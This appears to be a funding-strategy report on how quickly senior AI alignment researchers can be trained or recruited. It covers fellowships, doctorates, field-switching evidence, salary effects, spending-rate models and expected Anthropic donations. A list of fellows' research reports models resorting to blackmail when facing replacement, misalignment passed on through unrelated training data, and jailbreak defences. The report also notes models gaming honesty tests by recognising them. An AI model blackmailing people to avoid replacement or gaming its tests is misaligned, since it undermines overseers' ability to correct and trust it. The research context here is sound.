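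Research managers save mentors a little time. In the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor reported gaining four productive hours over the programme, and the median fellow reported gaining ten. Both estimated that they had accomplished about 10% more. If a fellow needs twelve hours of meetings, three mentors who each save four hours could together take one more fellow. These figures are self-reported and don't measure the quality of the extra supervision. A manager can notice that a project has stalled and get it moving again, but many good managers lack the research taste needed to tell a fellow that the question was never worth asking.

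Programmes can also choose people who are nearly ready, which raises s and shortens L for those admitted. Most already do this. Pivotal, a fellowship based on the same model, for example, accepts around 3% of applicants. But some of the gain is only apparent, because those people did part of their training before they applied.

It is also hard to tell who is nearly ready. Thomas-Walters describes an exercise in which a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating had hardly moved, but individual ratings had changed a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". With that much error, a programme that accepts 3% of applicants will turn away many people who are as good as those it takes.

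Some employers suggested work trials of about four weeks, used purely for hiring. According to MATS, an organisation could screen four or five times as many people this way but would get much less research out of them. These trials are compatible with calls for longer fellowships because they test only whether someone can work well in a particular team. They could cut months from the job search, but they wouldn't shorten the years of learning before and after it.

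An easier idea from the same interviews is for each mentor to fill in a standard assessment of the fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers already trust such judgements when they know the mentor. A standard assessment would let fellows with little-known mentors benefit too, and takes perhaps an hour to complete.

### Useful work during training

Fellows have already produced a good deal of useful research. According to Anthropic, its fellows have:

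- built and released tools for tracing the steps a language model takes internally to reach an answer;
- tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals;
- shown that a model can pass on a trait, including misalignment, to another model built on the same base, through training data that seems to have nothing to do with it;
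- developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) after seeing only a few examples, which became a key part of the safeguards on some of Anthropic's models.

Most of these projects took months. They would have been worth doing even if none of the fellows ever became senior, so the foundation could still benefit from the graduate's work if transformative AI arrives in 2029.

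How much a fellowship adds depends on how much of this research was the fellows' own work. Anthropic picked its best examples, and its mentors propose the projects. A mentor with an idea that good might have carried it out with a colleague, or done so alone later. But senior researchers usually have more ideas than time, so a fellow who tests one in four months adds something even if the idea was the mentor's. The later calculation includes whether the research outweighs the mentor's lost time.

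### Whether to start a doctorate

A doctorate provides several years with the same supervisor, which a fellowship can't. It also adds to the field's mentor capacity, because many professors don't mentor in any fellowship. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, argued in 2024 that more people entering AI safety should do a doctorate. In his view, it is good training in developing and evaluating research ideas, the skill that research leaders most need, and people who go straight into independent research or engineering jobs often miss that training.

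The objection is how long it takes. Someone who starts in autumn 2027 and takes the computer science median of 5.7 years will finish in mid-2033, more than three years after the trustees expect transformative AI and five years before Ord's median.

Like Hobbhahn, one respondent to the 2024 MATS survey chose to pause a doctorate. The respondent did so to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, do useful work directly and gain experience with the most advanced models. Another had returned to Imperial College London to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they don't need a doctorate or even a published paper, but Gleave's argument is about who ends up able to lead, not who can get into a fellowship.

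Students can leave a doctorate when something better comes up, as Hobbhahn did, so the graduation date matters less than the first two or three years, which the graduate should compare across paths. A job under a manager who has time to teach her is probably better on short timelines, since she would learn at least as fast and work on alignment from the start. If the alternative is independent research with no mentor, a doctorate under someone who works on alignment is better on almost any timeline. A doctorate under a supervisor with other interests is a much worse choice, because the graduate might spend the years before transformative AI learning to judge problems in a different field, and would still have to learn which alignment problems matter.

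## Recruiting experienced researchers from other fields

Recruiting an experienced researcher from another field should be faster than training a graduate. A physicist who has run a laboratory for ten years has already done most of what the graduate still has to do: choose problems, wait years to find out whether they were worth choosing, and teach students to run their own projects. The physicist would still need to learn how AI training might go wrong and what alignment researchers have already tried, but that is the quicker part to learn.

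That holds only if judgement carries over from one field to another. A solid-state physicist's sense of which experiments are worth running comes partly from remembering which ones have worked in that field, and some of it will be useless in alignment.

### What transfers and what doesn't

Machine-learning researchers can bring more of their skills and resources to alignment than researchers from other fields. They can already train models, they know which results tend not to hold up when rechecked, and many have students and computing power. They have to learn to study problems that appear only faintly in today's systems, such as a model behaving well because it can tell it is being watched. They also have to stop treating a higher benchmark score as enough to show that a method works, as most of machine learning does, because a model can score well on an honesty test by recognising the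 test.

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists are good at turning a vague worry into a definition and working out what follows from it. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses complexity theory this way. It proposes that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In the idealised version, if both sides play as well as possible, a judge who can only check short arguments can settle far harder questions than the judge could alone. Theorists have difficulty knowing which assumptions real neural networks satisfy. A correct proof may not apply to anything people will build, so theorists need either some experience with experiments or a colleague who runs them.

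Physicists know how to build a simplified model of a complicated system and check it against measurements. Most can program, but few have trained a large neural network, so they need about as much technical preparation as the graduate. Some also expect a few simple laws to explain a system's behavior, and there may be no such laws for a trained network.

Senior engineers can be useful within weeks because they build reliable systems and many have managed large teams. But they usually work towards goals someone else has set. Few have spent a year on a research question and then learned it was a bad one, so they still have to develop research taste.

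The table gives rough estimates of lead times in months, based on the typical length of each stage of the graduate's training that a recruit still needs. It assumes that the first three groups can set an agenda in half the time she would need, because some of their taste transfers.

| Stage | Machine-learning researcher | Theorist | Physicist | Senior engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting, and leaving the old job | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
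| Learning the subject | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Technical preparation | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| First alignment project | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leading a project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Setting an agenda | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Total** | **21** | **24** | **30** | **39** |

If the foundation approached all four in December 2026, the machine-learning researcher would be senior in September 2028 and the engineer in March 2030. The assumption about taste is the least certain, and there is some evidence on it from other sciences.

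### The pivot penalty

The largest measurement of what happens when scientists change subject comes from Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which *Nature* published in 2025. Their main sample is 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. For each author of a paper, they counted how often the paper cited each journal, and did the same for everything that author had published in the previous three years. If a and b are the two lists of counts, written as vectors, the size of the pivot is

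1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A pivot of 0 means the author cites the same mix of journals as before, and a pivot of 1 means there is no overlap. Someone who used to cite two journals equally, and now cites one of them and a new one equally, scores 0.5. If a paper has several authors, its pivot is the average of theirs.

Three 2020 papers on COVID-19 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had isolated new viruses from bats and camels scored 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new coronavirus. One who had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza scored 0.51 for a paper on a coronavirus vaccine. A third, who had modelled urban crime, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. A physicist's first alignment paper would probably also score near the top.

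Hill and colleagues then looked at how often papers became hits, meaning that they reached the top 5% by citations for their field and year. The hit rate fell from 7.4% for the smallest pivots to 2.2% for the largest. Average citations fell less steeply, from the 58th percentile for small pivots to the 36th for large ones. Large pivots are also harder to publish. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest.

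Some of that gap exists because the people who make large pivots write fewer hits anyway. Comparing papers by the same person shrinks the gap from 5.2 percentage points to about 3.9, going by the figures in Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* In Hill and colleagues' regressions, the penalty is also smaller within a person's work, by about a third in one sample and 45% in another. A funder should use the within-person figures because they better reflect what happens to a given physicist who moves.

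On this evidence, older scientists do not seem to adapt much worse, so funders have little reason to prefer a 35-year-old to a 55-year-old. Among all researchers who published in 2010, the penalty steepens with career age, but each extra year adds only 1.6% of the size of the basic penalty. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, for researchers with equal recent output, the penalty was if anything smaller for those ten or more years into their careers than for those in their first three. The samples are small, so that difference could be chance.

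None of this shows that changing direction causes the decline, because people may change direction when their ideas have run out. So Hill and colleagues studied scientists who had an outside reason to change direction. They compared 18,505 authors who had repeatedly cited, but not written, a paper that was later retracted with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected authors made larger pivots, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to the others. This is decent evidence of a causal effect, though a retraction also invalidates some of what the person knew, which a voluntary move into alignment does not.

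Good collaborators seem to improve all of a recruit's work without removing the handicap of being new to the field. COVID-19 papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and their authors worked unusually often with people they had never published with. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors wrote more successful papers, but within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots still did worse. Even so, Dashun Wang, one of the paper's senior authors, advises institutions to pair people who change fields with established scholars in the new one, which is surely right for a physicist entering alignment. Recruits therefore take up some mentor capacity too, though much less than graduates do.

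Wang told Physics World that changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially". The lead time depends heavily on how long that disadvantage lasts. The study can't show this because it compares each paper with the researcher's work from the previous three years, so a physicist who had published only alignment papers for three years would no longer count as having moved.

### Is the penalty real, and is it relevant?

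*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports an independent evaluation of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper. The single evaluator praised the data but thought the paper neglected the benefits of pivoting, and suggested that slow rewards or changing tastes among journals might explain the result. The evaluator also questioned measuring a change of subject by journal rather than by field. The published supplement has fairly good answers to two of these worries. The penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years, and it remains when Hill and colleagues use 154 fields in place of journals. The complaint about benefits is harder to dismiss, because the method scores papers one at a time. A scientist whose first paper in a new field fails may write an excellent fourth one because of it, and the method would not count that as a benefit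 of the move.

An opinion piece in Undark (2025) blames the penalty on the incentives of modern science, which it says punish curiosity. If established researchers ignore outsiders, the outsiders' work could be as good as ever and still go uncited. To see how much reputation might explain, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, where the readers should be roughly the same. The penalty was 26% smaller than in the ordinary within-person comparison. Larger pivots also go with lower stock-market valuations of companies' patents, and investors have no obvious reason to care whether an inventor is an outsider. So bias may explain part of the penalty, but probably not most of it.

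The pivot measure works less well for computer science. Computer scientists publish largely at conferences, and databases often treat each year's conference as a new journal, so a researcher who has not changed subject can appear to have made a large pivot. In ten small fields, larger pivots went with more hits, and the three biggest of those ten are in computing. The larger computing fields show the usual pattern of fewer hits with larger pivots, but I would not apply the exact percentages to machine-learning researchers, whose work appears mostly at conferences.

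The penalty may be smaller in alignment, because much of what alignment researchers know is less than ten years old, while an outsider to organic chemistry competes with people who have absorbed a century of results. COVID-19 offers a partial test, since in early 2020 nobody had years of experience with the disease. According to Physics World, the comparison covered 83,000 papers on COVID-19 and 2.63 million others from 2020. The COVID-19 papers did better than average, but the penalty remained, and papers by authors who had moved furthest did worst, as in other subjects.

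The results for separate fields are more encouraging. Among 2020 papers on topics other than COVID-19, larger pivots were associated with worse results in 89.5% of fields. Among COVID-19 papers, this was true in only 59.5% of fields, not far from the 50% expected by chance if there were no penalty. However, some fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, and noise alone pushes the share towards 50%. The papers were also too recent to have gathered many citations, so the test uses the quality of the journals that accepted them instead.

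I suspect the penalty for switching fields depends on whether other researchers have a head start. Vaccine researchers had one when the COVID-19 pandemic began, because they had spent years on similar viruses. In alignment, machine-learning researchers have a head start on experiments with language models, so a physicist who takes up that work will be at a disadvantage. Hardly anyone has a head start on some theoretical questions, such as what it would mean to prove that an AI system is safe.

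Even a large penalty would not make recruiting a bad idea. The penalty measures a scientist's work in a new area against work in familiar areas, either by established people or by the same scientist. The foundation is instead choosing between experienced researchers from other fields and recent graduates. A physicist may do worse alignment research than physics research and still do much better alignment research than a recent graduate. Hill and colleagues can't compare those two people because their sample leaves out anyone with fewer than five papers.

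### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The physicist must first be persuaded to change fields. The best evidence on how much money that takes comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which studied how biomedical researchers respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets aside money for particular topics. Scientists can ignore these calls for proposals and apply for ordinary grants on subjects they choose themselves. Myers used software that compares the topics of biomedical texts to measure how close each call was to a scientist's published work, then looked at who applied.

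A typical scientist had only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given funding call. The call's similarity to the scientist's past work mattered far more than the money it offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

According to Myers, a project one standard deviation less similar to a scientist's past work must offer about four times as much expected funding to be as attractive as a closer one. One standard deviation is a much smaller step than a move into alignment. In his example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and a project one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV.

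Recruiting a physicist might not cost many times as much as an ordinary grant. Myers's measurements partly reflect equipment, which in biomedicine often costs more than $100,000 for a single item, and a mathematician has no such laboratory to abandon. The scientists Myers studied could also continue their old work without losing anything. A researcher who believes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years has a reason to move that no vaccine researcher had, and may need little more than a salary and somewhere to work. I think the foundation should look for people who already want to move, because paying reluctant ones to change their minds would be very expensive.

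Myers found that the scientists who pursued the NIH's targeted grants were more productive, perhaps enough to more than offset the extra cost. Their earlier records did not show this difference, since both groups had published about 17 papers as first or last author before applying. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls averaged 10.3 such papers, against 9.0 for the others. COVID-19 also attracted strong researchers. In more than four-fifths of fields, researchers who took it up had better previous records than those who did not. An important new problem may bring in better researchers than a funder would expect from its usual applicants.

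*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) surveyed American academics about how hypothetical grants would affect their research. In general, the design of a grant had more influence on who would apply than on how they would then work. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A five-year alignment grant might therefore tempt a tenured professor to try something new, while a postdoc with no permanent job would probably avoid risks on the same terms.

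Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists for *Why researchers change direction*, and many of those who had changed course credited funding that left them free to do so. One compared some funders to trains, which can reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Collaborators were the other big influence. A physicist who spends three months in an alignment group before resigning from their current job gets both the freedom and the collaborators.

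### Who has moved into alignment

AI companies have recruited established academics for several years, and some produced useful work quickly. Samuel Bowman, a professor of natural language processing at New York University, joined Anthropic in 2022. That November he and his colleagues published *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, on how people could supervise AI at tasks they cannot do themselves. He later led alignment research there. But he had been writing about safety before he joined, so his preparation took longer than those dates suggest.

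Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, joined OpenAI in January 2024 while keeping his Harvard position. By December he had co-authored *Deliberative Alignment*, which describes how to train models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, went to OpenAI on leave in the summer of 2022. Within about five months he was describing a way to hide a statistical signature in a model's text, so that people could later check whether the model had written it. He returned to Texas after two years. His project applied cryptography, and it protects against people who pass off AI text as their own more than against AI systems with the wrong goals.

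Nelson Elhage, a senior engineer who had worked at the payments company Stripe, joined Anthropic in 2021 and by December of that year was first author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an early attempt to work out exactly how small language models compute their answers. That is very fast, but he was contributing to a line of research that Chris Olah had already begun, so it is weak evidence of how soon he could have set a research agenda himself.

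Physicists and mathematicians have had their own ways into alignment research. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has run fellowships since 2022 for researchers from sciences that study complex or intelligent behaviour. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, both worked with it. In May 2024, they and several colleagues predicted a geometric pattern inside small language models, using a theory from physics about what one must remember of a process's past to predict its future. They then found the pattern. Shai and Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, to continue this work.

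Daniel Murfet, who took longer, was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne when he began writing about neural networks around 2020. The methods he helped develop became the basis for the agenda of Timaeus, an alignment organisation that was founded in 2023 and that he later joined. The founding came about three years after his first work on the subject, which is somewhat longer than the time listed in the table for a theorist, but he was not trying to hurry and also had a university job.

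These people are easy to find because they succeeded. Their careers are good evidence that a recruit can publish useful work within a year, but they don't reliably indicate how many recruits do. Neither the programmes for scientists from other fields nor the companies seem to have published what share of their recruits went on to lead alignment projects, or how long that took.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the biggest attempt so far to recruit experienced researchers from other fields. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million and partners in several countries, and invited proposals from people in fields such as complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The project's research agenda describes alignment problems in the language of each discipline, so a game theorist can start from a question in game theory.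 In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries. The fund had grown to £27 million by then.

Those projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether anyone has become senior or will stay when the funding ends. There also seem to be no figures for how many grantees were new to alignment, and without them even a good set of papers would be little evidence about recruiting. The institute could easily address these gaps by recording each project leader's previous field and checking in 2028 what they are working on.

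### Newcomers who bring their old problems

A famous recruit affects what other people work on. Students want to join them, funders ask them to judge proposals, and beginners assume that whatever they study must be important. If they have misunderstood the problem, they can mislead much of a small field. Alignment has so few senior researchers that ten eminent professors who regard it as a branch of their old subject would have a lot of influence.

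In the life sciences, outsiders seem reluctant to compete with an eminent scientist while that person is alive. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied areas in which a leading figure died early. Afterwards, the leader's collaborators published less in the area and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

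This supports the worry about standing, but it is also one of the better arguments for recruiting outsiders. If alignment's existing leaders deter people with different ideas, the field may need newcomers with enough reputation to ignore those leaders.

Myers found that scientists move most readily to problems close to their own, so a funder who wants many good applicants should describe alignment in terms they already know. But the closer the description is to their old work, the more easily they can continue that work under a new name. The Alignment Project takes this risk deliberately in its agenda. I think that is reasonable for a first grant, since otherwise hardly anyone may apply.

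Yoshua Bengio, who is among the most cited computer scientists alive, turned much of his attention to AI safety in 2023. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. Such a system would answer the worry that AI will pursue the wrong goals, and few people already in alignment could have raised the money to try building it. The plan relies on probabilistic methods that his group had been developing for years, so a sceptic could call it an old research programme with a new justification. But whether those methods can produce such a system is a separate question from where they came from.

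So the origin of an idea is a poor reason to reject it. It is more useful to ask recruits, before the grant, what result would convince them that their approach does not help with advanced AI, and what they would work on then. Someone who cannot answer is probably looking for a problem to fit a method they already have. The foundation could also pay for a first project chosen jointly with an alignment researcher, and offer longer funding with fewer restrictions only after that. This would take away some of the freedom that Coburn's scientists valued. I would still insist on it if timelines are short, because a field that follows an eminent newcomer in the wrong direction for two years may not have time to change course.

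## What money can and cannot buy quickly

Graduates and recruits from other fields usually need more than a year to become able to do senior alignment work, so almost everyone who will do it in 2027 could already do it in December 2026. If funders offer more money for senior researchers before newcomers reach that level, salaries rise and researchers change employers, but the number of senior researchers hardly grows.

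### Pay rises before numbers do

The economist Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, starts from simple arithmetic. If researchers are the only input, spending on research, E, equals the number of researchers, N, times their average pay, w:

E = N × w.

Suppose alignment had 100 senior researchers earning $400,000 each, or $40 million a year. If funders added $10 million a year for salaries and nobody else could do the work, average pay would rise to $500,000, but the field would still have 100 senior researchers. An organisation could use the new money to hire one of them only by taking that researcher from another organisation.

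Goolsbee (1998) looked for this effect in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* by comparing US federal research spending from 1968 to 1994 with the pay of scientists and engineers in a large government survey. Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal research spending grew by 11% relative to the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If spending on physicists also grew by 11%, the increase bought only about 4.5% more of their work (1.11 / 1.062 ≈ 1.045).

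Pay also rose for electrical and mechanical engineers, but not for civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). That makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Firms without government money also had to pay their researchers more, so they could afford less research.

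Later evidence is more favourable to research spending. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied OECD countries over 23 years, according to ITIF (2021). The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes their estimate that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. Researchers' employment rose as well as their pay.

Both results can be right, because an industry can hire researchers from other industries much faster than a country can train new ones. The alignment field can fill junior posts this way, since many people in machine learning could start one within months if it paid enough, but it can't fill senior posts this way because very few people outside the field already know which alignment problems are worth working on.

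Higher pay eventually attracts more people, but they often arrive at the wrong time. High pay draws many students into a field, and they all finish training years later, when demand may have fallen. Pay then drops, fewer students enter, and the shortage returns. The labour economist Richard Freeman described this cycle as a cobweb in 1971. If high salaries in 2027 drew unusually many graduates into alignment, most of those who became senior would do so around 2032.

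Sometimes the number of students barely responds. Romer reports that American universities awarded about as many bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1995 as in 1981. Degrees in computer science rose in the mid-1980s and then fell back, even as personal computers and the internet spread. Master's degrees in engineering, which take much less time, rose by about 70%. Doctorates in natural science and engineering grew from about 12,500 a year in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995, but foreign students accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Many of them had done their first degrees elsewhere, so American universities were partly recruiting people other countries had begun to train.

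Romer mostly blames the universities. Science departments had little reason to expand, and they gave applicants almost no information about careers. His assistant asked 60 graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned, and none gave an answer, though eight of ten business schools did. Alignment fellowships can add places faster than a university department can, but they soon run out of mentors.

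A sudden increase in funding can also do harm when it stops. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, then held it roughly flat, so it shrank after inflation. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the surge and slowdown badly disrupted the job market for researchers and did little to improve the poor career prospects that put young people off science. The doubling also did not seem to produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend increasing funding smoothly and giving researchers temporary grants to help them through sudden cuts.

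They also suggest funding younger researchers over equally good older ones. Researchers learn from the work a grant pays for, and a younger one may have twenty more years to use what they learn. This argument is much weaker on short timelines. If transformative AI arrives in December 2029, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old have the same three years to use what they learn.

### Getting more from the existing researchers

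The table gives rough estimates of how soon different uses of money lead to extra research.

| Use of money | When the extra research begins | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for existing seniors | Within weeks | Their time to interpret results |
| Engineers for existing teams | 1–3 months | Seniors' time to direct them |
| Longer grants, to reduce fundraising | A few months | The time each leader now spends on it |
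| Pay that keeps a senior in the field | At once | Knowing who would otherwise leave |
| Hiring a senior from another alignment team | A few months | The other team loses that person |
| Recruiting a machine-learning researcher | About 21 months for senior work | Few want to move |
| Training a graduate | About 5 years for senior work | Mentor capacity |

Computing power is the easiest of these to buy. Alignment researchers use a tiny share of the world's supply, so they could double their purchases without affecting the price. Romer argues that paying for scientists' equipment directly is a cheaper way to give them more of it than subsidising research in general. Equipment made up only 5 to 7% of research spending at American universities in the 1990s, but computing matters far more in experimental alignment work. In Anthropic's fellowship, the computing budget is almost as large as the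 stipend.

How much extra computing helps depends on what is slowing the researcher down. Someone at a small non-profit who waits two days for every result could probably use several times as much. More computing would do little for a researcher who already has results she hasn't had time to think about, and even less for most theorists.

Engineers can run more of a team's experiments, but a senior researcher still has to decide which ones come first. Research managers save only a little of senior researchers' scarce time, according to MATS mentors.

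Longer grants can free up senior researchers' time without new hires. In most of the field's very small organisations, the main researcher probably also raises the money. If 35 leaders each spend six weeks a year on fundraising, the field loses about four years of senior researchers' time annually. Three-year grants could return much of that time, and they cost no more per year than one-year grants.

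Higher pay can help too, if it stops someone from leaving. In a field of 100 senior researchers where five leave each year, persuading two to stay adds two senior-years of work over the following year. To produce two new seniors at the one-in-four success rate assumed earlier, the field would have to train eight newcomers and wait years. But a general pay rise is an expensive way to keep two people. An extra $50,000 for all 100 would cost $2.5 million a year for each person who stayed because of it.

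### Competing with AI companies

The companies that build AI can outbid almost any foundation. In 2025 Anthropic advertised alignment research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares, while the UK's AI Security Institute offered at most about £145,000. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Those offers were for people who make AI more capable, but some alignment researchers have similar skills.

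Shares have since widened the gap. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of their shares, and buyers reportedly had trouble finding sellers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The company went public in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it now has 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires when they sell their shares.

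According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic also matches the shares that staff pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. A long-serving researcher who pledges $1 million of shares therefore directs $4 million to charity. Someone who joined the company partly to do good would find it hard to get a comparable offer from a non-profit.

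If Anthropic hired 20 more senior alignment researchers, its staff would grow by less than half a per cent. If all of them came from elsewhere in alignment, they would be 10 to 29% of a field of 70 to 200. Some would do better work there, with stronger models and more computing power. But a small organisation that grew around one person's ideas may not survive losing that person, and its junior staff would need someone else to supervise them.

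Romer accepts that paying to move scientists between employers can be worthwhile, but only if the funder is better than the market at judging where they should work. A foundation might have good reason to trust its judgment in one case, such as a researcher whose team has stopped working on an important problem, but it should be less confident about ten cases. The best candidates for a high salary are people who used to lead alignment research and now work on something else, because hiring them adds to the field and they need little retraining.

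### How fast should a funder spend?

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model of how quickly to spend money on AI risk. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for the event they want to go well. The model has a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists, donors who try to do as much good as possible per dollar, have set aside for the purpose. At each moment the funder chooses how much to spend on research, x, and how much on influence over AI developers, y. The rest stays invested. If M is the remaining money and r the rate of return, then

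dM/dt = rM − x − y.

Research spending builds a stock, R, which combines technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models in a single number. With Cook's best guesses for the inputs, it changes according to

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R.

The exponent of 0.3 gives spending diminishing returns. Doubling the spending in a given year produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Spending the same total evenly over three years produces slightly more than twice as much as spending it all in one. The last term means that research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence follows a similar equation but loses half its value in just under three years.

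The model then combines research and influence into one measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. A small improvement in preparedness raises a funder's chance of success a lot near S₀ but only a little far below it.

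The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model uses a probability for each date, p(t). It multiplies that by the chance of success on that date and adds up the results:

U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−0.02t) dt.

The final factor lowers the value of later success by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest U. Early arrival of AGI favours fast spending, because in the basic version any money unspent by then does no good. Diminishing returns and investment income favour spending more slowly.

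Cook and Corlouer concluded that the funder should spend at least 5% of its capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending at the time was no more than 3%. The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030. The figures in brackets show the improvement over spending a constant 4% a year. Some hard cases have a range because the text gives more than one figure.

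| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 6–8% (6% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

A foundation with $30 million that spent 35% of its remaining money each year would have about $8 million left after three years, ignoring investment returns. At 5% a year, it would still have nearly $26 million on the date its trustees expect transformative AI. But these rates apply to all the money in the field, so if other funders are spending too slowly, a small foundation may do best to spend everything at once.

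The exact percentages are out of date. The model starts with $4 billion for AI safety, based on an estimate of effective altruists' wealth in which Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the month after publication. A median arrival date of 2030 was eight years away then and is about four years away now. The model also requires choosing around 40 inputs, and Cook admits spending as little as five minutes on some of them. The case for spending faster when arrival is near is more reliable than the percentages, because it depends less on any one of these guesses.

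The model has no lead time, which is its biggest problem for decisions about training. A dollar spent on a new graduate adds to R immediately, just like a dollar spent on a senior researcher's experiments. One could include the delay by splitting x in two and letting the part spent on training add to R only after L years. If L were five, money spent on training in the five years before AGI would contribute nothing through senior work. A funder with short timelines would still spend quickly, but mostly on people who are already able, while a funder with long timelines would want to pay for training early.

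A second version of the model comes closer because it lets a community choose between building capacity, for instance by training people, and using it for direct work. But in that version capacity grows gradually, like savings earning interest, whereas real trainees may contribute no senior work until they finish training.

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the model to estimate the value of better forecasts, comparing timelines with medians of 2027 and 2039. At medium difficulty, a funder who was almost certain of the later timeline and then corrected the mistake gained 35 to 40%, while the opposite correction gained 20%. When safety was hard, the largest gains came from correcting false confidence in short timelines, probably because that mistake uses up money before research has advanced far enough to matter much.

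Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in short timelines made very little difference to how fast to spend. Trustees who already take both early and late dates seriously would therefore gain little from paying for more forecasts, at least for that decision. Trustees who are nearly certain of a particular date, whether early or late, have more reason to check it.

### The money coming from Anthropic

Donations from Anthropic's shareholders could soon far exceed earlier funding for alignment. The table uses the closing share price of $87.64 on 23 November 2026. Canelakes gives the number of shares in the company's fund and reports TechCrunch's estimates for the employees and the match.

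| Source | Approximate value | When it could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $49 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

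These amounts change with the share price, which moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. The founders' pledge is the least certain, because the company describes such pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees' money may also be slow to reach charities, because some of it will sit in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out.

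Much of the money will go to other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value, and suggests the fund might instead make large donations to traditional non-profits or give money directly to groups of people. Employees are more likely to support outside alignment research, according to Transformer, though they may also give to global health and political campaigns. Some organisations won't take the money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives to protect its independence.

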